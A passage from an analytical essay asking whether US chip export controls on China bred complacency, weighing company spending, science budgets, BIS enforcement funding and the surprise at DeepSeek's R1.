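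ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from May 2025, makes the narrower argument that American companies should be allowed to sell more chips to China because they need the revenue for research, but that the allied controls on chipmaking machines should stay. This argument is about lost income, so it would hold even if American companies never became complacent.

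Gina Raimondo, who ran the Commerce Department when it wrote the chip controls, sounded like one of these critics by the end of her term. She said in an interview reported in Tom's Hardware's *Holding back China's chipmaking progress is a fool’s errand* that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand", and that the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, mattered more than export controls. But she still saw a use for the controls. In Breaking Defense's *Trump’s threat to abandon CHIPS Act horrific idea, Raimondo says* (2024), she called them a "speed bump" and said the United States should hold China back where it could, but had better be ready to run faster. CSIS also accepts that keeping the most advanced chip technology from China makes sense.

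The slogan is a good argument against controls only if controls use up something needed for running. Controls use very little public money. BIS's budget for 2025 was less than half a per cent of the $52 billion in the CHIPS Act. But they cost companies revenue, as the satellite industry found. They may also use up political attention, which is harder to measure. After passing a popular bill against China, Congress may feel it has done its duty, or the debate may lead it to fund laboratories as well.

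### Have American companies slowed down?

American technology companies don't appear to have relaxed. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $31 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2022 and about $91 billion in 2025. Chip companies also spent much more on research, mostly because of the AI boom. The controls may still have reduced companies' effort, but any such effect must have been small compared with the pressure from other American companies.

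After the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. If that was true, holding back Chinese laboratories removes a little of the pressure on American ones. But he may have been mostly showing confidence, since the model OpenAI released later that week was due at about that time anyway.

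The controls might matter more in markets where American companies compete less with one another, such as open-weight models, where Chinese developers have led. A control that crippled Moonshot and Z.ai would give American companies less reason to improve their own open models. The controls haven't crippled either company, so nobody has been able to observe this effect.

### Has Washington neglected research and talent?

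Washington's record is much weaker than the companies'. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, Congress has funded chip factories more generously than scientific research. For the 2024 financial year, the act authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research. Congress provided about $9.1 billion, less than the year before. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half, and Congress rejected most of the cut.

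The government also undid some of its work on chips. CSIS had described a new body, the National Center for the Advancement of Semiconductor Technology, as crucial to joint research by government and industry. In August 2025 the Commerce Department took back $7.4 billion meant for it. A month later President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

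This is neglect by most standards, but it counts as complacency only if the controls helped to cause it. The officials responsible gave other reasons. A 2023 deal to limit federal spending squeezed the science budget. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the previous administration had set up the research centre unlawfully, and Trump said companies were using H-1B visas to replace American workers with cheaper ones. The visa problem is older than the chip controls. In 2009, the National Research Council's committee complained that foreign students had to convince a consular officer they would take what they learned home.

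Stated reasons aren't always the real ones, and a Congress more afraid of China might have protected science from the cuts. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Congress quickly found money for research and scholarships. But the clearest evidence of complacency would be legislators defending a smaller science budget on the grounds that China can't buy the best chips, and there is no sign of that.

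Breaking Defense reports that Trump wanted to replace the CHIPS Act's subsidies with tariffs on imported chips. Raimondo replied that tariffs "have their place" but couldn't substitute for investment in research, workers and infrastructure. Tariffs fit Arrow's theory better than export controls do, because they protect American chipmakers from foreign competitors in the U.S. market. Congress therefore has more reason to worry about complacency from tariffs than from export controls.

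The government has also supported industry better than science. The CHIPS Act had allocated $35 billion by December 2024, and in July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for building chip factories from 25 to 35 per cent. The export controls were already in force, so they do not seem to have led Congress to stop supporting the industry.

### Rules without inspectors

There is better evidence for the charge that officials mistake a written rule for an enforced one. In December 2023 Raimondo said that China must not get the most advanced chips and that enforcing the controls would take more money (Martin, 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). BIS's budget didn't grow in 2025, although the controls had become much more complicated. In early 2025 one BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia, the main route for smuggled chips.

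Raimondo's request shows that the official in charge wasn't complacent. Congress had praised the controls and then declined to fund them, which looks more like the Israeli army's mistake of thinning out the troops behind a fence. But Congress often underfunds agencies whose rules it supports, including agencies with no rival to be complacent about. Some members may have wanted to look tough without spending anything.

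Deliberate choices explain other gaps. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the diffusion rule, so nobody there could have believed it was working. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. If it took a scandal to get a response, officials weren't acting on what they already knew. Many of them wanted trade or a truce with China more than they wanted the rule.

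Attitudes to enforcement changed in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give BIS $414.2 million, more than twice its 2025 budget, though the committee's bill was not yet law. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* stresses limited resources and spending restraint, so the increase is a real sign that BIS is a priority. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports that members of both parties objected when an administration proposed cutting BIS's budget.

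BIS penalties on companies are also rising, while the government has cut back on training and outreach, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry. This could leave officials less informed, because exporters often see a suspicious order or a new way round a rule first, and they will report less to an agency that only contacts them to impose fines. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a bill that would create technical advisory committees for BIS. These could help with a problem the National Research Council's committee identified in 2009, that the people keeping the control lists don't know the latest research.

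### The surprise at DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost about $590 billion of its market value. Investors had realised that a Chinese company could build a model close to the best American ones with far fewer chips. They could have worked this out earlier, because DeepSeek had published a detailed account of V3, the model R1 was built on, in December 2024 and had been releasing good models for more than a year.

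Some people had missed this because they trusted the controls. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had chaired a government commission on AI and was one of the best-known commentators on competition with China. In May 2024 he said the United States was two or three years ahead. By November he was saying that Chinese models had caught up to a remarkable degree, which shocked him because he had expected the chip restrictions to hold them back.

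This is the kind of evidence that would support the charge of complacency, since Schmidt gave the export controls as his reason for underrating China. But he was a private citizen by then, and he corrected himself two months before investors did. Most of what the intelligence agencies believed is secret. Many Americans also thought of Chinese technology companies as imitators long before 2022, and DeepSeek would probably have surprised them even if there had been no controls.

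Controls can also make it harder to see what China is doing, even for people who are watching closely. CSIS says that American and allied chip companies can reportedly follow China's industry less well now that they do less business there. An engineer who services a machine in a Chinese factory every month learns how well the factory is doing. If the controls end those visits, her company loses that knowledge, and so does any official who used to ask her. To replace it, the government would have to pay for more analysts, translators and laboratories that take Chinese chips apart.

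Chinese AI models have become easier to track because anyone can download the open ones and test them. By July 2026 the British and American governments were jointly assessing Kimi K3's hacking ability soon after its release. They were watching more closely than before the DeepSeek shock while the chip controls were still in force, so controls evidently don't have to make a government careless.

Nobody can download a chip factory, though, and the first Chinese immersion lithography machines still came earlier than forecasters expected.
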